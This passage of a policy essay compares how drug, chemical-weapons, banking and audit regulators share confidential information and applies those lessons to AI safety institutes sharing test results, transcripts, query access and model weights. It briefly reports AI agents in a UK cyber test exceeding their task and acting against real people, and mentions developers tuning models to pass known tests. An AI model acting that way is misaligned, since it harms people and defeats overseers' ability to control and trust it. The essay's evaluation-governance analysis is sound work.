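- **January and March 2017:** The American trade representative signed the new annex on 19 January, and the EU's trade commissioner signed it on 1 March.
- **August 2017:** The FDA, the EMA and the European Commission announced the new confidentiality commitment, which the European Medicines Agency's *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections* (2017) called a milestone in carrying out the agreement.
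- **November 2017:** The duties to accept and send reports were due to take effect, provided the FDA had assessed at least eight EU authorities.

Until 2012, the two sides had a binding agreement, but the FDA had no statutory permission to send trade secrets without the owner's consent. It gained that permission in 2012 but did not meet the attached conditions for another five years. Each side also had to decide whether the other's inspectors were competent. The FDA assessed EU countries' authorities one by one, reading four inspection reports from each and the training files of the inspectors who wrote them. This test was separate from the one for keeping secrets, so an authority could in principle pass one and fail the other.

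Even without the treaty, Section 708(c) and the confidentiality commitment would have made it lawful for the FDA to send the full reports. Under the treaty, the FDA agreed to send them by a deadline. The treaty also required each side to accept the other's factual findings in most cases, which a confidentiality commitment doesn't do.

### Chemical weapons: a treaty with a procedure for leaks

Iran wanted the IAEA to copy the Confidentiality Commission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspectors visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making banned weapons. They may see a plant's processes and production figures, so the negotiators included rules for handling leaks in the treaty itself.

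Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate when a member state alleges a breach. The OPCW (2017) policy on confidentiality sets out what happens next:

1. The Director-General informs the states and staff involved, and checks whether there is enough evidence to go on.
2. If the evidence points to a current employee, the Director-General restricts that person's work or access to information during the investigation. In a serious case this can mean temporary suspension.
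3. The Director-General writes a full report for those directly involved and a version without the secrets, which any member state may request. If the investigation takes more than three months, those entitled to the full report, other than the people under investigation, should get a progress report.
4. The Director-General disciplines staff who broke the rules. Former employees can lose financial entitlements. After a serious breach that caused damage, the Director-General may also lift the responsible person's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

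A state that alleged the breach and is dissatisfied with the report can take the matter to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it makes recommendations. These aren't binding, but two states in a dispute can agree in advance to be bound by its decision.

The OPCW's confidentiality rules go much further than what the FDA and the EMA promised each other. The two agencies have no agreed procedure for investigating a leak and no duty to publish a yearly account of breaches, whereas the OPCW's Director-General must report breaches and alleged breaches to the member states every year. But the treaty offers little to a company whose secret has leaked. The company can't start a case before the Commission, the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, and the OPCW's policy leaves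 compensation to national governments.

A 1998 U.S. law, 22 U.S.C. § 6713, lets a company sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector takes or divulges its secrets. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, which normally protects a state from lawsuits it has not agreed to. A company claiming compensation for lost property in the Court of Federal Claims must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. The company then has to present enough evidence to make the leak plausible, and the government has to disprove it. This helps the company a lot because leaks are hard to trace.

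The government is supposed to recover the money afterwards. An inspector whose leak made the government liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, and a country that knowingly encouraged the leak faces at least five, unless the president waives them for national security. The company can be paid whether or not the government recovers anything. By contrast, a drug company that has signed the FDA's hold-harmless clause has agreed not to hold the agency liable.

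Section 6744 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code exempts companies' confidential business information from release under the Freedom of Information Act. It also requires the government to give information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and other member states as the Chemical Weapons Convention provides. The government must disclose information more widely if it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but it normally has to give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing.

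### Four tests

The FDA might send the EMA an unredacted report on a drug factory, and an American chemical company might give its government confidential data under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If something went wrong, it would be handled differently under the two arrangements.

#### A court orders disclosure

If a European court ordered the EMA to release the drug report, the EMA could keep its promise to warn the FDA and argue for secrecy, but it would have to obey. European judges would have no duty to apply section 708(c). The treaty might carry more weight with them, because the EU's international agreements bind its institutions. But lawyers could still dispute whether the opening reference to each side's own laws weakens Article 17's ban on publishing trade secrets.

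Section 6744 exempts the chemical company's data from disclosure under American freedom-of-information law. In other proceedings under American law, the government must provide the data if it is relevant, while keeping it as confidential as it can without impairing the case. A treaty backed by a statute can therefore protect information from public requests while still allowing its disclosure in some legal proceedings.

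#### A new government wants to stop sharing

An American administration that had fallen out with the EU could stop sending trade secrets at once, because both the commitment and section 708(c) leave sharing to the FDA's discretion. To end the treaty, it would have to give six months' notice and keep sending reports until the notice expired. But it could make the treaty much less useful by redacting the reports again.

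A president would find it harder to stop sharing the chemical data, because Section 6744 provides that information "shall be disclosed or otherwise provided" to the OPCW in accordance with the treaty. The president would have to persuade Congress to change the law or else break it. Whether sharing survives elections therefore probably depends more on whether the statute uses "may" or "shall" than on whether the international text is binding.

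The inspection agreement has survived one change of government. The Obama administration signed the annex on its last full day in office, and the FDA signed the commitment seven months into the Trump administration. But this was a mild test, since the new government apparently wanted the agreement to go ahead.

#### An official leaks

If an EMA employee leaked the drug report, the FDA's only remedy under the commitment would be to share less. The United States would have trouble prosecuting an official in Amsterdam, so any punishment would depend mainly on European law and the EMA's staff rules.

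An American official who deliberately leaked the chemical data could go to prison for up to five years under section 6744, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. Section 6744 also applies to OPCW staff, but the treaty may give them immunity for what they do in their work, and an American court might be unable to apply the statute until the Director-General lifts that immunity.

#### The recipient uses the information against the company

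A European regulator might learn from the FDA's report that the factory was dirty and block medicines made there. The company would have no good grounds for complaint, because the annex exists partly so that regulators can rely on each other's findings to protect patients. The commitment's limit on trade secrets rules out criminal prosecution, but not ordinary regulation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits foreign governments more tightly. A member state may use information it receives in confidence from the OPCW only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. Under the OPCW's policy, a breach can also involve misusing information to damage somebody's interests. But the American statute is loose about use at home, requiring the government to disclose a company's information to other federal agencies for enforcing the chemical weapons rules "or any other law". The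 company may therefore have more protection against a foreign government than against its own.

### Should regulators keep things informal?

Legal scholars have long debated a broader version of this question. *A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) describes a world governed partly through networks of national agencies that deal directly with one another. One chapter opens with a remark by Joel Klein, a former head of US antitrust enforcement, that frontline enforcers need to meet and solve practical problems together.

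Pierre-Hugues Verdier is more sceptical. In Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he argues roughly as follows:

1. National regulators answer to domestic politicians and industries, so they can't simply pursue what is best for the world.
2. When countries disagree about who should bear the cost of a rule, regulators can't offer a concession on some other subject. They weaken the rule, or powerful states impose their own version.
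3. Once the regulators have agreed, each is under pressure at home to cheat, and the network has little ability to monitor or punish it.

In his case studies, securities regulators in developed markets cooperated well against fraud because they wanted the same thing. Cooperation was much harder with offshore financial centres, some of which attracted business by asking clients fewer questions. The Basel Committee's rules at first led banks to hold more capital, but over time banks persuaded their national regulators to apply the rules more loosely.

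Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks against his criticism. It mainly argues that treaties also fail, and that large treaty bodies often become slow and inactive because they include so many states. It adds that coordination is worth having when everyone benefits, just as a contract is worth having when both sides want it. Still, it concedes that financial networks did little in the crisis then under way, and its support for them is qualified.

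The defender also lists "mutual recognition on drug regulation" among the achievements of networks. If this meant the US–EU agreement on inspections, the claim was premature, because the annex on medicines went unused for another eight years. Still, the agreement's history gives some support to informality. While the binding annex went unused, the FDA and the EMA wrote and revised several commitments, and their specialists discussed unapproved drugs in the clusters. They could act quickly because no legislature had to approve each new letter. Reviewers may also speak more freely if an unguarded remark can't become evidence in a dispute between states. And an agency that can leave easily risks less by joining.

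Verdier's argument applies best to agreements about standards, where a country can gain by being lax. Sharing a file is often closer to the fraud cases, where he found that networks work, because two regulators reviewing the same drug both want to know whether it is safe. The exception is a file that would embarrass an important domestic company. A regulator under pressure to protect that company can withhold the file without breaking a memorandum, and the foreign regulator may never know it existed. Once a regulator has asked for a file, a duty to reply within 30 days at least makes a refusal visible.

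Binding rules have two further advantages: they can give a company a remedy, as section 6713 does, and they have more legitimacy. A legislature debated the American statutes in public, while agencies usually settle the terms of a memorandum among themselves, even though companies' secrets are at stake. Informal networks also involve politics. In *Regulatory Networks*, Newman and Zaring (2013) note that international relations scholars have paid particular attention to how power works inside them. A regulator that holds files other regulators want can probably dictate much of a memorandum to a smaller regulator.

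The 2017 annex also discouraged delay. It would terminate in July 2019 if the FDA had not assessed every EU country's authority for human medicines, with extensions for authorities that sent their paperwork late. The FDA therefore risked losing the whole arrangement if it stalled, a risk that the general right to withdraw in the 1998 text had not created. The annex remained in force after the deadline, and the Joint Sectoral Committee's *Decision No 2536/2023* (2023) set a schedule for assessing the authorities that oversee veterinary medicines.

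## Judging whether a foreign authority can keep a secret

The chemical weapons treaty sets out in detail what happens after a leak, but an authority about to send a secret abroad would rather know beforehand how likely a leak is. It can check three things about the recipient:

- **Legal authority:** whether the recipient may lawfully refuse when a journalist, a competitor or another ministry asks for the file.
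- **Record:** whether it has kept such files confidential in the past.
- **Technical security:** whether somebody could steal the file.

An authority can do well on one of these and badly on another. The EMA had held the FDA's certificate for more than three years when hackers took Comirnaty documents from the EMA's server. The exceptions in EU law that let the EMA refuse requests for documents could not prevent the theft.

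### How the FDA decides whom to trust

The FDA relies on a foreign agency's own written assurances when sharing confidential commercial information, and the officials listed in the FDA's *Disclosure of Non-Public Information to Foreign Government Officials* (2020) may approve these disclosures. Only trade secrets require the Commissioner to certify that the agency has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them.

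The word "demonstrated" suggests that Congress wanted evidence that a foreign authority protects information in practice, as well as a review of its laws. But section 708(c) doesn't define the word, list the evidence the Commissioner should consider, or set an expiry date for the certificate.

The published commitments give the Commissioner's conclusion but not the reasons for it. In the 2017 text on the FDA's website, the EMA and the European Commission's health department make statements about their own powers, and the FDA's willingness to share is "based on" these. Some of the evidence therefore comes from the recipients themselves. By then the FDA had also been exchanging commercial information with the EMA for 14 years, which was probably better evidence that the EMA could protect it than any statement.

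Outsiders have had to guess at the rest. Schwartz (2017), in *Another Brick in the Wall*, a post on a law firm's blog, could say only that the FDA had "presumably been unwilling or unable" to certify European agencies before 2017. Lutter and Zorn (2016), two former FDA officials, looked at the agency's cooperation with Europe more generally in *Improving Regulatory Cooperation*. They found ample information about its agreements but no useful information about how it was carrying them out, and recommended that it report on this periodically.

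The certificate also doesn't show how the agencies that hold one differ. In the FDA document *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, Britain's regulator states without qualification that it has the authority to protect FDA information, and that it won't publish any without permission from the owner, the person concerned or the FDA. The EMA claims that authority only where an exception in EU law applies. A company would have good reason to prefer the British commitment, but the Commissioner certified both agencies in the same words.

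### One agency at a time

In August 2017 the FDA told Brennan that it expected to conclude the separate commitments with national regulators "expeditiously", using the EMA's text as a template.

An archived FDA list shows how long this took. The drug commitments with agencies in Croatia, Denmark and Slovakia have the same date as the one with the EMA. By the end of 2017, the FDA had drug commitments with agencies in 21 of the 28 countries then in the EU. Sweden was the last country, with a commitment dated June 2019. The speed of the early commitments suggests that the FDA had either done its checking beforehand or checked only lightly, but the list doesn't show which.

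A national agency may also have to deal with regional ones. Germany solved this with a commitment from ZLG, a joint body of the German states, which the FDA treats as binding the state authorities too. ZLG made the commitment only in October 2019, when the FDA already had commitments with two German federal agencies.

Spain's agency accepted an extra condition instead. If it needs to tell regional authorities about something the FDA has sent, it must describe the matter in general terms, remove any non-public information, and get the FDA's agreement to the text before sending it. This is sensible for an agency that can protect a file itself but can't vouch for everyone it works with. It would be slow in an emergency, but the FDA expects the need to be rare.

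### What the FDA does when a partner leaks

The FDA's best evidence about a partner may come after it starts sharing information. Under a 2023 FDA staff guide, officials who learn that a foreign agency has disclosed FDA information first consider whether to halt further sharing. Any official with the power to share can decide to stop. The FDA asks the foreign agency to return or destroy every copy, confirm in writing that it has done so, and notify the company that owns the information. The FDA then looks for the cause and may request better computer security or retraining. If it doubts that the partner can protect information at all, it may propose ending the commitment.

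FDA staff record each incident in a tracker, which lists the partner's standing as "Positive" (no previous issues), "Previous Disclosures" or "Not Sharing". The tracker is the closest thing in the FDA's system to a measured record. It is internal, so a company can't look up the past behavior of a regulator that wants its confidential information.

The guide also says that foreign agencies have committed to report any suspected breach, including a cyberattack, within one day of discovering it. The 2017 texts from the EMA and Britain's regulator contain no such clause. Newer commitments may include one, but for these two partners the FDA seems to be relying on goodwill or some other understanding.

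### The EU's test for bank supervisors

Under EU law, a supervisor from outside the EU may take part in a supervisory college only if its confidentiality rules are equivalent to the EU's "in the opinion of all competent authorities", meaning the EU supervisors concerned. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, compares the rules and publishes the result so that these supervisors don't each have to study the same foreign statutes.

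The EBA's *Guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality and professional secrecy regimes* (2022) set out four principles. The foreign regime must:

1. contain a concept of confidential information;
2. place a duty of professional secrecy on the authority;
3. restrict how the authority uses confidential information;
4. restrict whom the authority may pass it to.

One published EBA assessment covers the financial regulator of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre in the United Arab Emirates, and gives a one-word verdict, "Equivalent". For each principle, the EBA lists the provisions it relied on. Most come from the centre's Financial Services and Markets Regulations, but the EBA also cites the regulator's code of conduct, its confidentiality policy, a clause in its employment contracts and an article of the national penal code.

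This is more open than the FDA's certificate, because a lawyer can look up the provisions and disagree. But the entry gives no reasons why the provisions are good enough, and no information about whether the regulator has ever leaked anything or how well it protects its computers.

The EBA has published these assessments since 2015 and revised the list several times. EBA (2025) updated it in December 2025, partly because Serbia had replaced three articles of its banking law that the earlier assessment relied on, and China had replaced its banking regulator with a new body. The EBA found both countries' regimes equivalent. It also confirmed the two main British financial regulators, along with authorities in Australia, Montenegro and Peru.

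China's place on the list shows that "equivalent" is meant narrowly. The EBA compares the rules that apply to the authority, and EU supervisors decide whether they need to cooperate with it or should admit it to a college. A bank might also want to know whether other parts of the Chinese government could get the file in practice. It can't learn that from a table of statutory provisions, for China or for any other country on the list.

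National supervisors don't have to accept the EBA's view, but they must make every effort to comply and must report whether they do. If a supervisor doesn't reply by the deadline, the EBA counts it as non-compliant.

### How IOSCO screens applicants

IOSCO asks each regulator that applies to sign its memorandum to answer a questionnaire about its legal powers and to supply the relevant laws. Regulators that have already signed check the answers, and a group of senior IOSCO officials decides whether to accept the applicant. The applicant must show that it can keep information secret and that it can obtain bank and brokerage records and send them abroad, since a regulator that could not collect evidence would be useless to the others.

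For years, IOSCO kept a separate list of members that lacked the required powers but had formally committed to seek them from their legislatures. From 2013 it added the penalties described earlier, such as the loss of votes. The screening therefore also gave regulators an argument to take to their own finance ministries, and the growth in signatories suggests that the argument often worked.

### The tests compared

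| | FDA, for trade secrets | EBA, for bank supervisors | IOSCO memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | Does the agency have the authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secrets? | Do its secrecy rules match the EU's on four principles? | Can it lawfully gather evidence, share it and keep it confidential? |
| Who decides | The Commissioner | The EBA advises and EU supervisors form their own opinion | Other regulators, through IOSCO |
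| When it is repeated | The statute sets no date | When a law or an authority changes, among other occasions | When a signatory appears unwilling or unable to comply |
| How approval can end | The FDA stops sharing or proposes ending the commitment | The EBA amends its list | IOSCO removes the signatory |

It is hard to tell whether any approval has ever ended. The FDA's tracker has a "Not Sharing" entry, which shows that the FDA has planned for the possibility, but the guide lists no foreign agency with that status. The EBA's 2025 summary reports only favourable results. Either every recipient has protected the information it was given, or authorities prefer to send less information and let an embarrassing relationship lapse than to withdraw approval formally.

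### Law is only part of the problem for AI

A legal test would still be useful to AI institutes. If the law required an institute to publish whatever it held, its director's promise of secrecy would be worthless, and a lawyer could discover this in a week. The EBA's method would also save work. Ten institutes assessing one another would carry out 90 assessments, while a single shared assessor would need only ten.

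A track record would be harder to obtain, because the institutes are young and B can't show that it protects secrets until somebody trusts it with some. Institutes could start by sharing less dangerous material, as the FDA did with the EMA. But a clean record is weak evidence that an authority can prevent theft, since the authority may never have held anything worth a serious attack.

None of the three tests requires an examination of the recipient's computers before any files are sent. Oddly, section 708 of the drug Act requires contractors that receive companies' confidential information from the FDA to take the security precautions prescribed by regulation (subsection (a) in the U.S. Code), but sets no such condition for sharing trade secrets with foreign governments (subsection (c)). "Demonstrated ability" could be read to include computer security, but the text does not require the Commissioner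 to read it that way.

The omission matters most for a model's weights. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no court order will get every copy back. The most useful published yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the attacker that each should probably stop:

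1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states' cyber forces;
5. those same states' highest-priority operations.

These levels describe defences, so an institute doesn't reach one by being part of a government or by having strict secrecy laws. An institute would be unwise to publish its defences in detail, so a developer can't judge them from a website. Somebody with the right expertise would have to inspect them in confidence and try to break in. They would have to repeat this as attackers improve, because a system that was safe last year may not be safe now, whereas the EBA can reasonably wait to reassess Serbia until it amends its banking law.

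### How much assurance each request needs

The **test report** needs the least protection. If A removes any instructions for misusing the model, a leak would mostly embarrass the developer or help its competitors, much as a leaked drug review would. A legal assessment like the EBA's, a written commitment and ordinary government computer security would probably be enough. Spain's condition would be useful if B had to brief other ministries, because B could describe the findings in general terms and let A check the text first.

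For the **transcripts and technical documents**, A should also want evidence of B's security, perhaps at RAND's third level, because an insider or a criminal group could immediately use a method for defeating the safeguards. The one-day reporting rule in the FDA's guide would be more useful here than it is for medicines, because a developer that learns of a leak quickly may be able to block the method before many people try it, whereas a drug company can't make its process secret again. If the technical documents reveal how the developer trained the model, prompt notice won't help much, so B may have to read them on the developer's premises.

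**Access to the unreleased model** requires different protection depending on what B would hold. If B uses a login, it has to protect the login and its own records of the tests, and the developer can cut off an intruder. The weights stay with the developer, so the developer's security matters more than B's. If B wanted the weights themselves, it would need protection against states, at RAND's fourth or fifth security level. An institute that could not show this protection should not receive the weights, even if its legal protections were equivalent and its record spotless.

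## Sharing documents about a product and giving access to the product

An institute that can't protect a model's weights may still be able to test the model by sending it questions, which doesn't require a copy. Drug regulators rarely need to make this distinction. When the FDA sends the EMA a file on a cancer drug, the EMA's reviewers learn about the drug but can't treat anyone with it, and someone who stole the production method would still need a factory to make the drug. With an AI model, anyone who can send it questions is already using it. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains, in describing models whose developers publish the weights, that anyone who has the weights can also train the model further or inspect it.

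Sharing samples of a medicine is a closer but still imperfect comparison. Suppose a medicine-testing laboratory sends 20 tablets to a foreign laboratory for a second opinion. The foreign laboratory now has the product itself, but it uses up the tablets by testing them and can't easily make more. An institute that received a model's weights could test them as often as it liked, and so could anyone who copied them.

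AI institutes also need the product more than drug reviewers do. A drug company runs the trials and submits the results, so a reviewer can assess the drug without handling it. An AI institute usually produces its own evidence by running the model, which, unlike reading a drug file, can itself do harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, after restricting the agents' internet access and arranging to monitor tests as they ran.

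### Visiting scientists at the FDA

Regulators sometimes let foreign officials see a secret without taking it away, as nuclear inspectors do under managed access. The FDA can do this for drug reviewers. Under section 20.89 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it may show confidential commercial information to a foreign scientist who is visiting its premises, on these conditions:

1. The visit is part of a joint review or long-term training programme authorised under section 708 of the drug Act, and the review is in the interest of public health.
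2. The FDA keeps physical control over the information.
3. The scientist signs a commitment to keep it confidential.
4. The scientist declares in writing that they have no financial interest in the industry of a kind that would bar a member of an FDA advisory committee from the same review.

The scientist may even see trade secrets, without the company's consent, if the joint review or training requires it. The scientist's home agency must also have given the usual written promise of secrecy, so the FDA has a commitment from both the scientist and the agency.

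The FDA can't add exceptions to section 301(j) by regulation. But it presumably treats a scientist working under its control more like the health department's own staff, who may see trade secrets, than like a foreign government.

Physical control stops visitors from leaving with the file, but they can still remember what they read. A chemist could easily remember one temperature from a drug application, even though nobody could memorise the whole document. Similarly, someone who tested an AI model at the host's office could remember a sentence that defeats its safeguards, though not the model's weights. AI institutes could also copy the rule on financial interests, because a tester who owned shares in a rival developer might profit from what they learned.

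### American inspectors in Hong Kong

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created to oversee the auditors of public companies, negotiated much broader access in China. Many Chinese companies sell shares in the United States, but for more than a decade Chinese authorities obstructed the PCAOB's inspections of these companies' auditors. To put pressure on China, Congress passed a law in 2020 that would ban trading in the companies' shares on American markets if the PCAOB found for three years running that it could not inspect their auditors fully. The PCAOB made its first such finding in 2021.

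In August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. As the PCAOB (2022) described the terms, its inspectors could:

- choose the firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities;
- see complete audit papers with nothing removed, and keep information as needed;
- interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in the audits.

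*U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, a note by the law firm Miller Canfield, calls the protocol and two accompanying agreements the most detailed arrangement the PCAOB had reached with any foreign jurisdiction.

The PCAOB then tested it by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to a PCAOB fact sheet (2022). The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual, according to the PCAOB's announcement of the results. The inspectors examined two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They first chose five audits and later added three, one of them because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They deliberately picked types of audit that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned companies.

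The inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong, and the Chinese authorities also transferred two large batches of documents for them to take away, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 findings, which reset the three-year count toward a trading ban.

The PCAOB judged for itself whether its access was complete, and inspectors can't easily tell whether someone has hidden a document from them. However, the inspectors found numerous potential deficiencies in the audits, similar in type and number to those they find in other first inspections. This is some evidence that the firms hadn't cleaned up their files beforehand.

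An AI institute visiting a developer or another institute would want similar terms. It would want to choose its own tests, see the model's unedited answers, question the engineers, and keep enough records to support its conclusions. The PCAOB got these terms backed by the threat of a trading ban, and most AI institutes can make no comparable threat.

### From test results to weights

Institute B can receive anything from a page of scores to the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what testers gain from different kinds of access with what might leak. The table is based mostly on that analysis and is ordered from least access to most.

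| What B gets | What B can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | How the model scored on A's tests | The model's general strengths and weaknesses |
| Transcripts | How the model behaved, and whether A made mistakes | A's questions, dangerous answers, ways to defeat the safeguards |
| Supervised queries | How the model answers B's own questions | B's questions and methods |
| Queries with safeguards off | What the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards | Dangerous answers, or help with a crime if a tester is dishonest |
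| Inspection of internals | Hidden abilities and behaviour that questions miss | The model's design, and possibly some of its weights |
| A copy of the weights | Whatever B has the skill and computers to find | The whole model, permanently |

Developers can share test results in more or less detail. In one case, OpenAI told METR, an organisation that tests AI models, only that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Such a confirmation reveals almost nothing about the model, but it gives the tester a little more confidence.

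Testers want the safeguards off because they can't tell from a refusal whether a model could have done what they asked, such as explaining how to attack a power station. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US institute's parent agency, says developers frequently supply the institute with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. A dishonest tester could use such a model to plan a cyberattack, so the developer has to trust the tester more than if the safeguards were on, even though the weights stay on the developer's own computers.

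Methods of inspecting a model's internals require different levels of access. With the least access, the tester sees the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. This makes results more precise, because the tester doesn't have to repeat a question many times to see how often the answer changes. But an outsider can also use these probabilities to work out some of the model's dimensions. With the most access, the tester can view and alter the signals inside the model as it works. This can uncover dangerous abilities that questioning misses, but it can also help a skilled attacker reconstruct parts of the model.

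A tester doesn't need a copy of the weights for most of this. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the tester run the analysis through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). They prefer testing on site because it gives the most control over sensitive material, though they expect governments to resist foreign testers for fear of espionage.

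How long testers have access also matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and another tester, Apollo, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. In a few days, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. B might learn more from a month of ordinary queries than from three days with the model's internals.

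### What AI institutes have tested together

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly, according to AISI. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, AISI had published detailed results for only these two models and had evaluated 22 others without naming them.

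The international network of institutes began more cautiously. For its first joint exercise, in autumn 2024, it chose Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights were already public, and three public sets of questions. Because none of this was secret, the exercise provides little evidence about whether the institutes could share an unreleased model, but it provides good evidence of why they might want each other's transcripts.

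Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on the same school maths problems. The American institute scored it at 96.4%, and Singapore's at 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on answer length. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If the institutes had exchanged only test reports, they would have known that their scores differed but probably not why.

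On a reading test, the American institute scored the model almost ten percentage points higher than the British institute did. This time the gap came from different methods, not a mistake. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. Because a score depends partly on how hard the tester tried, B needs to know A's methods to interpret A's report.

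The network held a second exercise in February 2025 and a third that July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The third, on AI agents, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

Developers now mostly deal with each institute separately over unreleased models. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. That month Microsoft agreed to let both the American and British institutes test its models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Like the joint reactor reviews, these parallel agreements largely avoid the legal problem of sharing.

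Politics can affect whether an institute gets access to a model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, but had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not shown to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

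The Trump administration soon reversed the request, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). These reports don't show that the two institutes compared their results on the same unreleased model. They do suggest that A's government could end B's access with an informal request, even if the developer was willing to give access and no secrecy law prohibited it.

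B also can't rely on A's published reports. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) still names it as a testing partner, so the two may be sharing more in private than they publish.

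### Are supervised queries enough?

Supervised queries look like a good compromise, for the following reasons:

1. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so B can't lose them.
2. B asks its own questions and doesn't have to trust A's report.
3. The developer or A can watch what B does and stop any misuse.

All three points are mostly right, but they mainly concern the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers have secrets too. They define a *mutual privacy problem* as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the tester may need to see how the model works, while the developer may want to see what the tester is doing with it. Supervision makes the tester's side of this problem worse, because the supervisor can read the tester's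 questions.

B has several reasons to hide its questions from the developer. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, the model may do well because it was trained on the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A developer that knew B's methods could also adjust a model to pass B's tests without making it safer. And if B tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, the questions themselves may contain dangerous information.

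If B's staff run their tests at A's offices, A may also see their methods. B's questions could reveal which of its country's computer systems it is worried about, which it might not want even a friendly government to know. A drug reviewer who visits the FDA reveals much less, because they can read a file without telling anyone what they suspect.

The simplest remedy is a contract in which the developer promises not to record B's questions. This is easy to set up and may often be enough, but B cannot easily check that the developer keeps the promise, and an engineer could break it by accident.

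### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

Trask and colleagues tested a technical remedy that uses a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. A test works roughly like this:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. The developer and the tester each compare it with the software they agreed to use.
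3. The developer sends the weights into the enclave and the tester sends the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the tester the overall scores. It then shuts down.

Each side must also approve the other's code before it runs. If part of the code is secret, the enclave can restrict that part to a list of approved functions that can't send data out.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial of the idea in 2024. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic, but used a freely available model and only five rows of test data. For the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the testers supplied private questions from a safety benchmark. Singapore's institute ran a separate set of private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Google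 DeepMind (2026) says the testers couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions.

This is probably the best available answer to the problem of secret questions, but the pilot was an easy case in some respects because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and was already available to the public. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered it unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The pilot makes it seem more likely that they can, but whether they can handle the largest unreleased models is still uncertain.

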